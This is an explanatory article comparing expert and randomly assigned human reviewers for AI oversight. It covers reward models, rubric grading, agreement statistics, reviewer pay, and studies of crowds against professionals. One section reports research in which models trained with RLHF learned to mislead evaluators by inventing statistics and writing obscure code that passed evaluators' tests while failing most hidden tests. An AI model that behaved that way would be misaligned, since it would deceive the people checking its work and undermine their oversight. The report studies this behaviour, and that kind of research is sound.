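# Expert or randomly assigned reviewers for AI oversight

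## What reviewers do and how work is assigned to them

AI developers rely on people to check what their systems produce. These reviewers compare and grade answers, inspect finished work and search for ways to make a system misbehave. Developers use the findings to train models, measure them and decide whether to release them. For each check, a developer can choose a specialist in the subject, pick someone at random from a broad pool, or use one of many arrangements in between. The choice affects which errors reviewers catch, how much the checking costs and whose standards the model learns.

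When someone asks a chatbot how much lisinopril to take for high blood pressure, the right dose depends partly on their kidney function and whether they already take a diuretic. The developer could send the chatbot's answer to a pharmacist, who deals with such doses every day. It could also send it to any doctor, including a dermatologist who last prescribed the drug years ago, or to a randomly chosen contractor. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, drawing on a July 2023 Bloomberg investigation, describes internal training documents in which Google had contractors judge lisinopril dosage advice from Bard, its chatbot at the time. For some answers, the guidelines did not require "a rigorous fact check" and let contractors rely on what they already knew or a quick web search. Some tasks had a three-minute deadline. Fortune (2023) reported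 that the same contractors assessed answers about state laws, without specific expertise in those either.

### Four kinds of check

In a *preference comparison*, the reviewer sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, explains that the method is popular because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Reviewers often mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly keep only which answer was preferred before they train on the data.

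Those choices train a *reward model*, a second model that learns to predict which outputs people rate highly. In the standard method the reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the probability that a reviewer prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

An answer has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen when the two scores are equal, and about a 73% chance when it leads by one point. Training adjusts the scores to make the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The developer then uses the reward model to score new answers from the chatbot, and trains the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers.

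Two features of this procedure matter for the choice of reviewer. First, as Lambert points out, the winning answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. If both answers give a dangerous dose, the reviewer still picks one. Second, the formula does not include who made the choice, so a pharmacist's considered verdict counts the same as a contractor's guess unless the developer adds weights. A contractor who cannot tell which dose is right will probably decide on something else, such as tone or length. Lambert lists wordiness, formatting and flattery among the biases that pass from preference data into finished models.

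*Rubric grading* replaces the overall impression with a written list of criteria, the rubric. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes how this works in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI answers in medical conversations. Each criterion carries a positive or negative number of points, and the grader records whether the answer met it. An invented rubric for the lisinopril answer might give 6 points for a correct starting dose and 4 for a warning about kidney disease, and subtract 5 for advice to double up after a missed pill. An answer with the right dose, no warning and the bad advice would earn 6 − 5 = 1 point out of a possible 10. Averaging such results over many questions gives a benchmark score. Rubrics also let a developer split the work, because a pharmacist can write the criteria once and a generalist or an *LLM judge* (a language model that grades the output of AI systems) can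 apply them thousands of times.

In *review of finished work*, the reviewer judges whether a complete product does its job. Fortune (2026) reports that contractors for Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train AI, evaluate how well a system writes a financial memo or drafts a legal brief. The reviewer may have no second version to compare and no complete list of criteria. The worst fault in a memo may be an omission, which is hard to notice for someone who has never written such a memo.

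In *red-teaming*, reviewers write inputs themselves, looking for ones that make the system behave badly, rather than judging answers they are given. Assigning the work therefore means deciding who attacks which part of the system. The reviewers return a collection of failures, with the prompts that produced them.

A release decision usually draws on several of these tasks. A developer might require a minimum benchmark score, and no unrepaired red-team finding above a certain severity, before it lets the public use a model. The effect of one mistaken judgement depends heavily on the task. A single wrong preference comparison has little effect among thousands of others, unless many reviewers make the same mistake. But a red-teamer who dismisses a real hazard as harmless may be the only person who looked at it.

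### Three meanings of "expert"

Credentials such as degrees, licences and job titles are the easiest kind of expertise to verify. GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm that supplies reviewers to Google, divides them into generalist raters and "super raters". The Nation (2025) reported that super raters earn more for the same kind of work because they usually hold master's or doctoral degrees. But a degree helps only to the extent that it is relevant to the question. The journalist Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers for a Guardian article, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025) reprinted in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing*. One of them, a super rater, received several questions a day that he felt unqualified to handle. Shortly before the interview, he had to check the accuracy of one answer on astrophysics and another on mathematics, with "no knowledge"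 of either.

Testing reviewers' skill on the task itself is a stricter standard. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had its data annotators take tests in areas such as coding, finance and medicine to sort them by strengths and interests, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. A good mark in a medicine test doesn't directly show that a reviewer can do what the lisinopril example requires, which is to notice a wrong dose in a fluent paragraph within the time limit. To measure that, a developer has to mix in answers with known faults and count how many of those faults the reviewer finds.

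The third meaning of expertise is familiarity with how AI systems fail, for example by inventing a source or stating a guess confidently. People don't gain this familiarity from credentials. Nieman Lab described how the data company Outlier recruited Carla McCanna, a journalism graduate, as a "writing expert" although she had no experience of data work, machine learning or the tech industry. People can gain it through long exposure to these systems, even without specialist knowledge of the subject. After Google's AI search summaries told a user in 2024 to put glue on pizza, a super rater told Bansal, in the article that Casilli reprinted, that people who had been rating the model "weren't really that surprised".

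A *matched expert* is a reviewer the developer chose because their training or experience fits the item's subject. A *generalist reviewer* has no special training in that subject. Both labels depend on the item, so a physicist with a doctorate is a matched expert on astrophysics and a generalist on blood pressure. Neither label implies experience with AI.

### Routing and lotteries

*Routing* is the rule that decides which reviewer, or which kind of reviewer, gets an item. A simple form of routing lets reviewers skip items they aren't qualified to judge. Until December 2024, Google's raters could skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, new guidance then told raters not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge. They were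 to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked expertise in the subject. One contractor objected that the purpose of skipping had been to pass the item to someone better.

Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that because they rate only the parts they understand, the change should not make Gemini less accurate. It added that the ratings do not directly alter its models and are used in aggregate to measure them. This defence is fair for a question about layout but weaker for one about a drug dose, where the part the rater can't assess is the part that could hurt the patient. If nobody follows up on the rater's note, the rating is included in the average even though the answer's most important claim was not checked.

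*Random assignment* means giving out an item by lottery, and the result depends on who is in the draw. Suppose that a developer has 1,000 reviewers, of whom 20 are pharmacists. A lottery over all 1,000 would send the lisinopril answer to a pharmacist 2% of the time. If three people review it, the chance that at least one is a pharmacist is about 6%. A lottery among qualified reviewers would always send it to one of the 20 pharmacists. The developer still has to decide who qualifies, because if any doctor does, the answer could go to the dermatologist.

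"Random" describes how a reviewer is assigned and "generalist" describes the reviewer's background, so a reviewer can be one without the other. If a pharmacist is chosen by lottery to review a question about medication, the assignment is random but the reviewer is an expert in the subject. A manager who sends every medical question to a trusted colleague with an English degree is choosing a generalist, but not at random. People who argue for "random reviewers" may want ordinary readers, or they may only want to stop anyone from picking the judge, and evidence for one of these proposals often doesn't support the other.

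### Agreement and accuracy

When several people review the same item, developers can measure *inter-rater agreement*, the extent to which reviewers give the same judgement. The crudest measure is the share of items on which two reviewers match. This share is high whenever one verdict is much more common than the other. For example, two people who each mark 90% of items "safe" at random will agree 82% of the time. Better measures correct for this chance agreement.

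In this invented example, two generalists score four answers about drug doses from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (excellent). The last column gives the *reference answer*, the score the developer treats as correct, which here comes from a pharmacist.

| Answer | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items rather than from noise or differences between raters. The simplest of its several versions suits a system where each item may get different reviewers. With that version, the estimated variance here is about 2.04 between answers and 0.25 between scores for the same answer, so the ICC is 2.04 / (2.04 + 0.25), or 0.89.

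*Krippendorff's alpha*, which bears the name of the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, compares the disagreement that reviewers show with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

For scores like these, disagreement is the average squared difference. The two reviewers differ by 1, 0, 0 and 1 on the four answers, so the observed disagreement is 0.5. Pairing all eight scores in the two columns, regardless of which answer they belong to, gives an expected disagreement of 4. Alpha is 1 − 0.5/4, or about 0.88. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means that reviewers disagree more than chance would predict. Alpha also works with more than two reviewers and when some scores are missing, so it is useful when no two people have graded quite the same set. With a different measure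 of disagreement, it also works for categories such as "safe" and "unsafe".

Both results are high, even though both reviewers liked answers 3 and 4, which recommend ten times the proper dose in clear, friendly prose. Neither formula uses the reference column, so the results would be the same however wrong the reviewers were. When reviewers are wrong on the same items in the same direction, their mistakes are called *correlated error*. Low agreement is in a way more informative, because if two people give opposite verdicts on a question with one right answer, at least one of them is mistaken.

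Organisations can also push reviewers into agreement. GlobalLogic gave the same cases to several raters and called a consensus meeting when their ratings differed. One worker told Bansal that in practice the more domineering rater "bullied the other" into changing their answers. Casilli, whom Bansal also interviewed, said that people with more cultural capital or more motivation may sway such a group and skew its results. The bullying is one worker's account of one contractor, but in any organisation, ratings that people revise after talking to each other are no longer independent. A developer who wants to know how much reviewers agree therefore has to use the scores from before the meeting.

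### From crowd workers to paid professionals

Much of this work began as low-paid piecework for non-specialists, and a good deal of it still is. Google's contractors earned as little as $14 an hour in 2023. By September 2025, workers said, GlobalLogic was starting generalist raters at $16 and super raters at $21. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Respondents' median wage was $15 an hour, and 87% said they regularly received tasks without adequate training. The sample is small and both organisations campaign on the issue, but the finding fits what Google's raters told reporters.

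Over the same period, developers began to pay for professionals. According to workers, GlobalLogic expanded its team of super raters from 25 in 2023 to almost 2,000, before layoffs in 2025 cut the combined workforce of super and generalist raters to roughly 1,500. xAI made the most abrupt switch, laying off at least 500 of the 1,500 people on its annotation team on September 12, 2025, the night after it gave them the tests in coding, finance and medicine. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators, Business Insider reports* (2025), the company told staff that it was cutting back its generalist "AI tutors" and announced publicly that it would expand its specialist tutors tenfold.

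By November 2025, companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing were recruiting bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, in some cases for hundreds of dollars an hour, according to Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that in October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer. The same article reports that experts made up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

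Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that xAI spent the first months of 2026 recruiting accountants, scientists and comedians, then paused its hiring of specialists by early June, although hundreds of experts remained on the team. Advertised rates are a poor guide to typical pay. Mercor's listings in January 2026 ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, but Wilkins, in *AI Companies Are Treating Their Workers Like Human Garbage*, wrote that companies like Mercor had scrapped thousands of contracts and restarted the work at much lower rates. Reviewers whose pay can be cut this way have financial interests of their own.

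Even with those cautions, the gap in price is large. An hour of the attorney's time, at $400, costs as much as 25 hours of a generalist rater's time at GlobalLogic's starting wage, so for the same price a developer could have 25 generalists each spend as long on an answer as the attorney would. Developers can also have to wait for experts. Lambert notes that they have to book data in high-demand areas such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead.

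## The case for matching each item to an expert

A specialist may be worth a much higher hourly rate if there are mistakes that only someone with the right training can see. A generalist reviewer can tell when an answer is rude, off topic or cut short, but would see nothing wrong with a fluent answer that recommends ten times the correct dose of lisinopril.

When reviewers approve wrong answers, the harm spreads beyond the people who read them, because training on those approvals shapes the model's later answers. If reviewers approve a wrong dose stated confidently as readily as a right one, training rewards the model for sounding sure but not for getting doses right. Collecting more judgements from the same kind of reviewer doesn't help if they all miss the same error.

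### How much outsiders miss

In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Specialists wrote the questions and tried to make them "Google-proof", meaning that a clever person with a search engine would still fail. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% of the questions correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They could use the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes on a question on average, ten times as long as Google allowed its contractors for some of their checks.

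The experts' 65% covers every question the writers submitted, including weak ones, and it rises to 74% after discounting mistakes the experts recognised afterwards. The writers were trying to produce questions that outsiders would get wrong, so the outsiders' 34% is evidence of how wide the gap can get rather than how wide it is on an ordinary question. The selection is stronger in GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset that has become a standard test for new models. Rein and colleagues kept a question in Diamond only if both experts got it right and most outsiders got it wrong, so part of the gap there comes from how they chose the questions.

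Non-experts also struggle to judge disputed answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a statistical search for wrong answer keys in popular AI tests. The auditors treated GPQA's keys as correct because non-experts couldn't reliably judge them. Their method still flagged six of 165 GPQA questions, on which the stronger models tended to agree with each other but not with the key. The auditors suspect that the models chose a plausible wrong option, but a non-expert can't tell whether that is so or whether the key is wrong.

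The best models have since overtaken the experts on this test. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when GPQA came out. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1 had outscored the people with PhDs whom the company recruited to answer the same questions. By September 2026 the top score in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* ranking was 95.45%, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models because scores could barely rise further. Outsiders still find the questions as hard as before, but a developer now has less to gain by hiring a specialist, because an expert who disagrees with the best models on an exam question with one right answer is probably wrong. The case for experts therefore has to rest mainly on work that has no answer key.

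Translation is work of that kind, and researchers have had professionals and crowd workers rate the same translations on the same scale. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, took entries from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual machine translation contest, and mixed in translations by people. The raters scored each passage from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). A separate group of six professionals then went through the translations marking individual errors. A major error cost 5 points, most minor ones cost 1, and a passage too garbled to analyse cost 25. These are some of the average scores for English to German:

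| Translation | Crowd workers (0–6) | Professionals (0–6) | Error points (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator B | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human translator A | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Weakest machine | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

The crowd workers' scores fall within half a point of each other, while the professionals' scores spread over nearly two points. The most revealing disagreement is over the paraphrase, which linguists produced by rewording an existing translation as freely as they could. Crowd workers ranked it below two of the machines, while professionals saw that it was correct and ranked it above all of them. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easy to check word by word. From Chinese to English, the crowd ranked a machine first and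 one of the two human translations seventh out of ten, whereas the professionals ranked both human translations highest. With only the crowd's scores, a developer might have claimed that its system translated as well as a person.

Professionals produced the error counts that this study uses as its standard, so comparing scores against them can't reveal a fault that professionals share. Method also matters as well as training, since the contest's official English–German scores matched the error counts poorly even though they came from researchers and translators, not crowd workers. The two groups of professionals ranked the systems in nearly the same order but agreed only moderately about individual passages. Still, these limitations don't easily account for the results of the comparison on a common scale, and several automatic metrics tracked the error counts better than the contest's human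 scores did.

The gap between expert and crowd ratings might have grown as translation systems improved. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting crowd ratings used older and worse systems. Anyone can spot a garbled sentence, but once a system stops producing them, the remaining errors are mostly ones that only a translator would notice.

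### What training does with missed errors

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the second half of the argument, that a model trained on fallible judgements learns to look right. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training with a reward model. In one task, a small language model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choices. In the other, a second model wrote short programs to solve set problems.

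For the reading task, the researchers trained the model twice, once against a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments and once against one built from general chatbot preferences. They had too few human judgements of programs to build a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot, people checking a program wrote two or three simple tests for it, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

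For 250 questions, they then asked people to judge output from before and after training, without saying which was which. The 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each item. The ten programmers, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task and source of reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
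|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the output was barely more often correct. In the first row, the readers were wrong more than half the time after training, which is worse than guessing at random. Neither group had stopped trying, because the readers used their full three minutes with or without training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code.

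The trained reading model had become better at inventing statistics and at staying consistent when it defended a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58% of the full set.

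When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models did improve and misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the reward rather than training itself, as the case for experts requires. But the study did not vary the evaluators' skill, and its programmers already knew their subject. A matched expert with ten minutes might be fooled by the same tangled code. The experiment supports hiring specialists only if they miss fewer errors under the same deadline, and the medical studies offer more direct evidence on that.

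An alternative is to give the generalist better help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged a model's answers with extra assistance. Overall, they did no better than people who only talked to the model, though the model was already highly accurate, which left little room for improvement. More encouragingly, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) had two equally capable AI systems debate questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries that call for specialist knowledge. After accounting for the judges' prior beliefs, the researchers found that human judges corrected themselves, while weaker AI models acting as judges mostly did not. In a debate, each side has a reason to point out flaws in the other's case that the judge might miss, which is much of what a developer hires an expert to do. It is still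 unsettled whether debate can replace the expert in routine grading.

### Putting a number on expertise

The standard formula for preference comparisons treats all reviewers alike. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, add a number, β (beta), for how reliable a reviewer is on the comparison at hand:

P(reviewer prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (r_A − r_B))).

Here r_A and r_B are the true values of the two answers, not a reward model's estimates, and the difference between them is the *reward gap*. At β = 0 the reviewer picks at random, and a higher β makes the reviewer more likely to pick the better answer. β depends on the question as well as the person, so a pharmacist can have a high β on drug doses and a low one on contract law.

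Suppose answer A is better than B by one point. A pharmacist with β = 3 picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^−3), or about 95%. A generalist with β = 0.3 picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.3), or about 57%, and would reach 95% only if the gap were ten points. This fits the experience with translation, where untrained raters were useful as long as the mistakes were gross. If the developer spends the money on 25 such generalists, their majority vote is right only a little over three-quarters of the time, even if they err independently.

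A learner that ignores β misreads people's choices. Suppose it is trying to determine whether A or B is better by one point. If the generalist picks B, the learner should multiply the odds in favour of B by e^0.3, or about 1.35. If it mistakes the generalist for a pharmacist, it will multiply them by e^3, or about 20. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in simulations that overestimating people's reliability does more harm than underestimating it, and they advise erring on the low side when β is hard to estimate.

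Daniels-Koch and Freedman measured how ignoring expertise affects learning, using four simulated reviewers, each reliable in a different region of the task. A program learned to balance a pole on a cart in one task and to make a two-legged figure walk in the other, guided only by the reviewers' comparisons of its attempts. When the researchers assigned each comparison to a random reviewer, the program's average final score was 396 on the pole and 259 on walking. When they sent it to the reviewer with the highest β for that comparison, the scores were 756 and 890. There were only five runs of each, and the pole scores varied so much between runs that the improvement there is much less certain than the improvement in walking.

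The experimenters also found comparisons on which none of the four was reliable, because the two attempts came from different regions. A developer faces the same difficulty with a question about how a drug's side effects bear on a negligence claim, because the question falls between the pharmacist's expertise and the lawyer's. Matching works only as well as the boundaries between specialisms fit the questions.

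The bigger limitation is that the experimenters used each reviewer's true β to pick the most reliable one. A real system would have to estimate β because, as Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge, no developer knows its true value for real people.

### When a less reliable reviewer is more informative

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that the developer should not always ask the reviewer with the highest β, even under the model's own assumptions. A reviewer who never errs reveals which answer is better but not by how much. Reviewers who sometimes err do so more often when the answers are close, so their error rate helps the developer estimate the size of the gap.

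The pharmacist with β = 3 picks the better answer at least 99.98% of the time whether the gap between the answers is three points or six, so no realistic number of choices would distinguish the two gaps. The generalist with β = 0.3 picks it 71% of the time at three points and 86% at six, a difference that is fairly plain after a hundred independent choices.

A learner that has to make trade-offs needs to know how much better one option is than another. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that recommends AI conferences to a doctoral student and asks professors which kinds of paper are more relevant. Benchmark papers are worth 5 points to the student and theory papers 1. One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory, and another has 20% application papers and 80% benchmarks. If an application paper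 is worth 8 points, the first conference is better, averaging 6.6 points per paper to the second's 5.6. If it is worth 6, the second is better, by 5.2 to 5.0. A perfectly reliable professor would rank the three kinds of paper in the same order in both cases, so the system can't learn from those answers which conference to recommend.

Barnett and colleagues turned this into a rule for choosing reviewers. Before each comparison, the learner calculates which reviewer's answer is expected to bring its estimates closest to the truth, and asks that reviewer. In simulations with 21 reviewers, whose β ranged from 0 to 4, the rule beat both always asking the most reliable reviewer and choosing at random. The learner began with high-β reviewers to determine which option was better, then moved to lower-β reviewers to estimate by how much.

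The result depends on the strong assumptions that the learner knows every reviewer's β, which stays the same across questions, and that all mistakes follow the formula. Under the formula, mistakes are a kind of noise that becomes rarer as the gap between the answers widens, and a reviewer always has at least an even chance of choosing the better answer.

A bias that reviewers share breaks the second assumption. Suppose that 80% of generalists prefer the fluent overdose to a correct but dull answer. No positive β can produce that result if the correct answer has the higher value. A learner that uses the formula would therefore rate the overdose higher, and with β at 0.3 the gap would be ln(4)/0.3, or 4.6 points. Adding reviewers with the same bias would only increase the learner's confidence in that ranking.

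Adjusting β does not reliably fix this. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, focused on the most intense moments, or were too optimistic about outcomes. Fitting β to their behaviour improved learning for the first two biases but made no difference for optimism. Barnett's result is therefore a reason to value reviewers who make occasional mistakes on close calls, but not reviewers who all make the same mistake, as experts can too.

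### Adding the price

In Barnett's simulations, asking a reviewer costs nothing. Active Teacher Selection, Freedman and colleagues' method, gives each reviewer a cost as well as a β, and the system chooses both when to ask and whom. At every step, it either acts on what it has learned so far or pays to ask a particular reviewer a question. It plans several steps ahead, weighing the cost of an answer against the better decisions it might lead to.

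In the conference example, three professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50, so the first answered at random and the second did barely better. The only penalty for asking one was a day without a recommendation. The system earned more and learned the papers' values more accurately when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random. With random professors, it typically failed to find the best conference. The test somewhat favors choosing, because about two-thirds of randomly assigned questions go to professors whose answers carry little or no information.

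A second simulation used more realistic prices, with medical tests in place of reviewers. The system had to choose the best option among two COVID-19 vaccines and no vaccine. A symptom survey cost $1.20 and had a β of 0.36, an antigen test cost $42 with a β of 1.32, and a laboratory PCR test cost $62 with a β of 2.54. Methods that tested on a fixed schedule found the best vaccine but spent too much on tests. A method that never tested earned slightly more than Active Teacher Selection during the trial but never identified the best vaccine. Active Teacher Selection found it with few tests. For AI oversight, this suggests paying for the pharmacist when the verdict could change what the developer does, rather than for every answer about medicine.

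Freedman and colleagues also offer a way to estimate β. The developer gives all reviewers comparisons with the same reward gap and a known better answer, then takes the logarithm of each reviewer's ratio of right to wrong answers. Someone who is right 95% of the time scores ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, and someone right 57% of the time scores about 0.3. In simulations, the estimates were close to the true values. But someone has to know the better answer first, so for drug doses a pharmacist must already have judged the comparisons. A reviewer's score on drug doses also doesn't show how well they would judge contract law. Freedman and colleagues warn that the estimates could track seniority, education or cultural background. A system that relied on the estimates would then consult some groups too rarely and lose what those people know.

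## The case for drawing reviewers at random from a broad pool

A developer that assigns reviewers by lottery doesn't need to estimate anyone's β, so it can't exclude people because of a bad estimate. People who favour random assignment give three main reasons: independent judgements cancel out one another's mistakes, questions of value need judges who resemble the people an AI system will affect, and a draw is hard to rig. Each reason can hold without the others. For example, a group's average estimate of the correct dose of lisinopril can be right or wrong whether or not the group represents the people affected.

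### How a majority can beat its members

The oldest version of the argument that mistakes cancel out is about voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces it to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French Enlightenment mathematician who published the first jury theorem in 1785. In the theorem, a group chooses between two options, such as guilty or innocent, by majority vote. Each member has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and the members err independently. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

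Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. For any odd number of voters n, the calculation adds up every outcome in which more than half of them are right:

P(majority is right) = sum of C(n, m) × p^m × (1 − p)^(n − m), for m from (n + 1)/2 to n,

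where C(n, m) is the number of ways to pick m voters out of n. Eleven voters who are each right 60% of the time reach about 75%, and 101 of them reach about 98%.

The same arithmetic makes a group less accurate as it grows if its members are usually wrong. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote is right about 25% of the time with 11 voters and about 2% with 101. In the fluent overdose example, if 80% of generalists prefer the overdose to the correct answer, a majority vote among 11 of them will pick the correct answer about 1% of the time. A developer may mistake a large majority for strong evidence.

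Condorcet's guarantee requires reviewers to be both competent and independent over the same set of questions. Independence is as hard to secure as competence, and Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that meeting one condition makes the other harder to meet. Suppose reviewers check doses with a quick web search, and nearly all of them are right when the top result is right and wrong when it is misleading. Over all questions, each reviewer may be right well over half the time, but their mistakes aren't independent because they read the same page. Among the questions with a misleading top result, the reviewers' remaining differences may well be independent, but each reviewer is usually wrong.

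### The error of an average

Reviewers often give scores rather than votes. Suppose that an answer deserves a score of T, and that reviewer i gives it

score = T + b + e_i,

where b is a bias that the whole pool shares and e_i is the reviewer's own deviation. The deviations average zero over the pool and have a standard deviation of s, and the deviations of any two reviewers have a correlation of r.

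The average of k reviewers misses T by b plus the mean of their k deviations. Its expected squared error is therefore b² plus the variance of that mean. To get the variance, add up k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of r × s², then divide by k²:

[k s² + k(k − 1) r s²] / k² = s² [r + (1 − r)/k].

The result is

expected squared error = b² + s² [r + (1 − r)/k].

Only the last fraction contains k. Hiring more reviewers shrinks it towards zero, but leaves b² and s² × r exactly as they were.

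Some invented figures, for scores out of ten, show how much this matters. An expert with b = 0.2 and s = 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40. A generalist with b = 0.3 and s = 1.5 has one of 2.34, almost six times as large. This is what happens when the developer averages several such generalists:

| Number of generalists | Error if r = 0.05 | Error if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.34 | 2.34 |
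| 5 | 0.63 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.77 |

When r is 0.05, ten generalists almost match the expert and eleven do slightly better. When r is 0.3, no number of generalists can match the expert. A developer could hire 25 generalists for the price of one $400-an-hour attorney, and they would clearly be the better purchase in the first case and clearly the worse one in the second, even though individual skill is the same in both.

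To estimate r, a developer has to compare the reviewers' scores with known answers, not just with each other. Experts' errors correlate too, so a second and third expert add less than they would if their errors were independent.

The breadth of the pool matters mainly because it affects r. Reviewers who work in one office, learn from the same guidelines and settle their differences in consensus meetings, as GlobalLogic's did, are more likely to deviate in the same direction than strangers with different backgrounds.

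Random assignment also helps when only one person reviews each answer. If a developer sends every answer to the same generalist, who scores a point too generously, the benchmark average will be a point too high no matter how many answers the generalist scores. If the developer instead draws a new reviewer at random for each answer, some will be generous and others harsh, and over thousands of answers their biases will mostly cancel.

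### How crowds have done against professionals

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tested crowd workers on five language tasks that experts had already labelled. They hired the workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. They collected ten labels for each item, and the 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

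In the most detailed of the five comparisons, workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions, such as anger and joy, and for how positive or negative they were overall. On the six emotions, an individual expert's ratings agreed more closely with the other experts' ratings than an individual worker's did, with average correlations of 0.58 and 0.42. But the averaged ratings of four workers did as well as a single expert's. The number of workers needed ranged from two for anger, disgust and sadness to nine for surprise, and for fear even ten fell just short.

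On the other tasks, ten workers voting together were 89.7% accurate at deciding whether one sentence followed from another, while experts had agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of items. The workers put events in the right order 94% of the time. When asked which kind of president a passage referred to, they matched the expert key in all but one of 177 cases. The key had classed the president of Egypt as the head of a company, and the workers voted nine to one against that label.

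Snow and colleagues then used a small set of expert labels to weight the votes. In the simplest version of their method, a worker's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, which Freedman and colleagues also use to estimate β. Someone who guesses therefore gets zero weight, and someone who is usually wrong gets negative weight. The fuller version also corrects for each worker's biases. It raised accuracy by about four percentage points on the sentence task and three on the ordering of events, so a few hours of an expert's time can improve many cheap judgements.

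Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict the emotions in headlines. For five of the seven ratings, it did better when trained on one label per headline from a pool of crowd workers than on a single expert's labels for all the headlines. They suggest that each expert had strong personal leanings, whereas the crowd labels came from several people whose leanings offset each other. Changing reviewers from item to item lets their leanings offset each other in the same way.

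All five tasks required little more than good English, and Snow and colleagues chose them partly because non-experts could learn them easily. The crowd workers who rated translations for Freitag and colleagues had a harder task, and they preferred literal translations to better ones.

Checking news is closer to what AI reviewers do, because someone has to decide whether a claim is true. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk each rated 20 randomly chosen articles after reading only the headline and opening lines, which took about 36 seconds per article. Half also saw the publisher's name.

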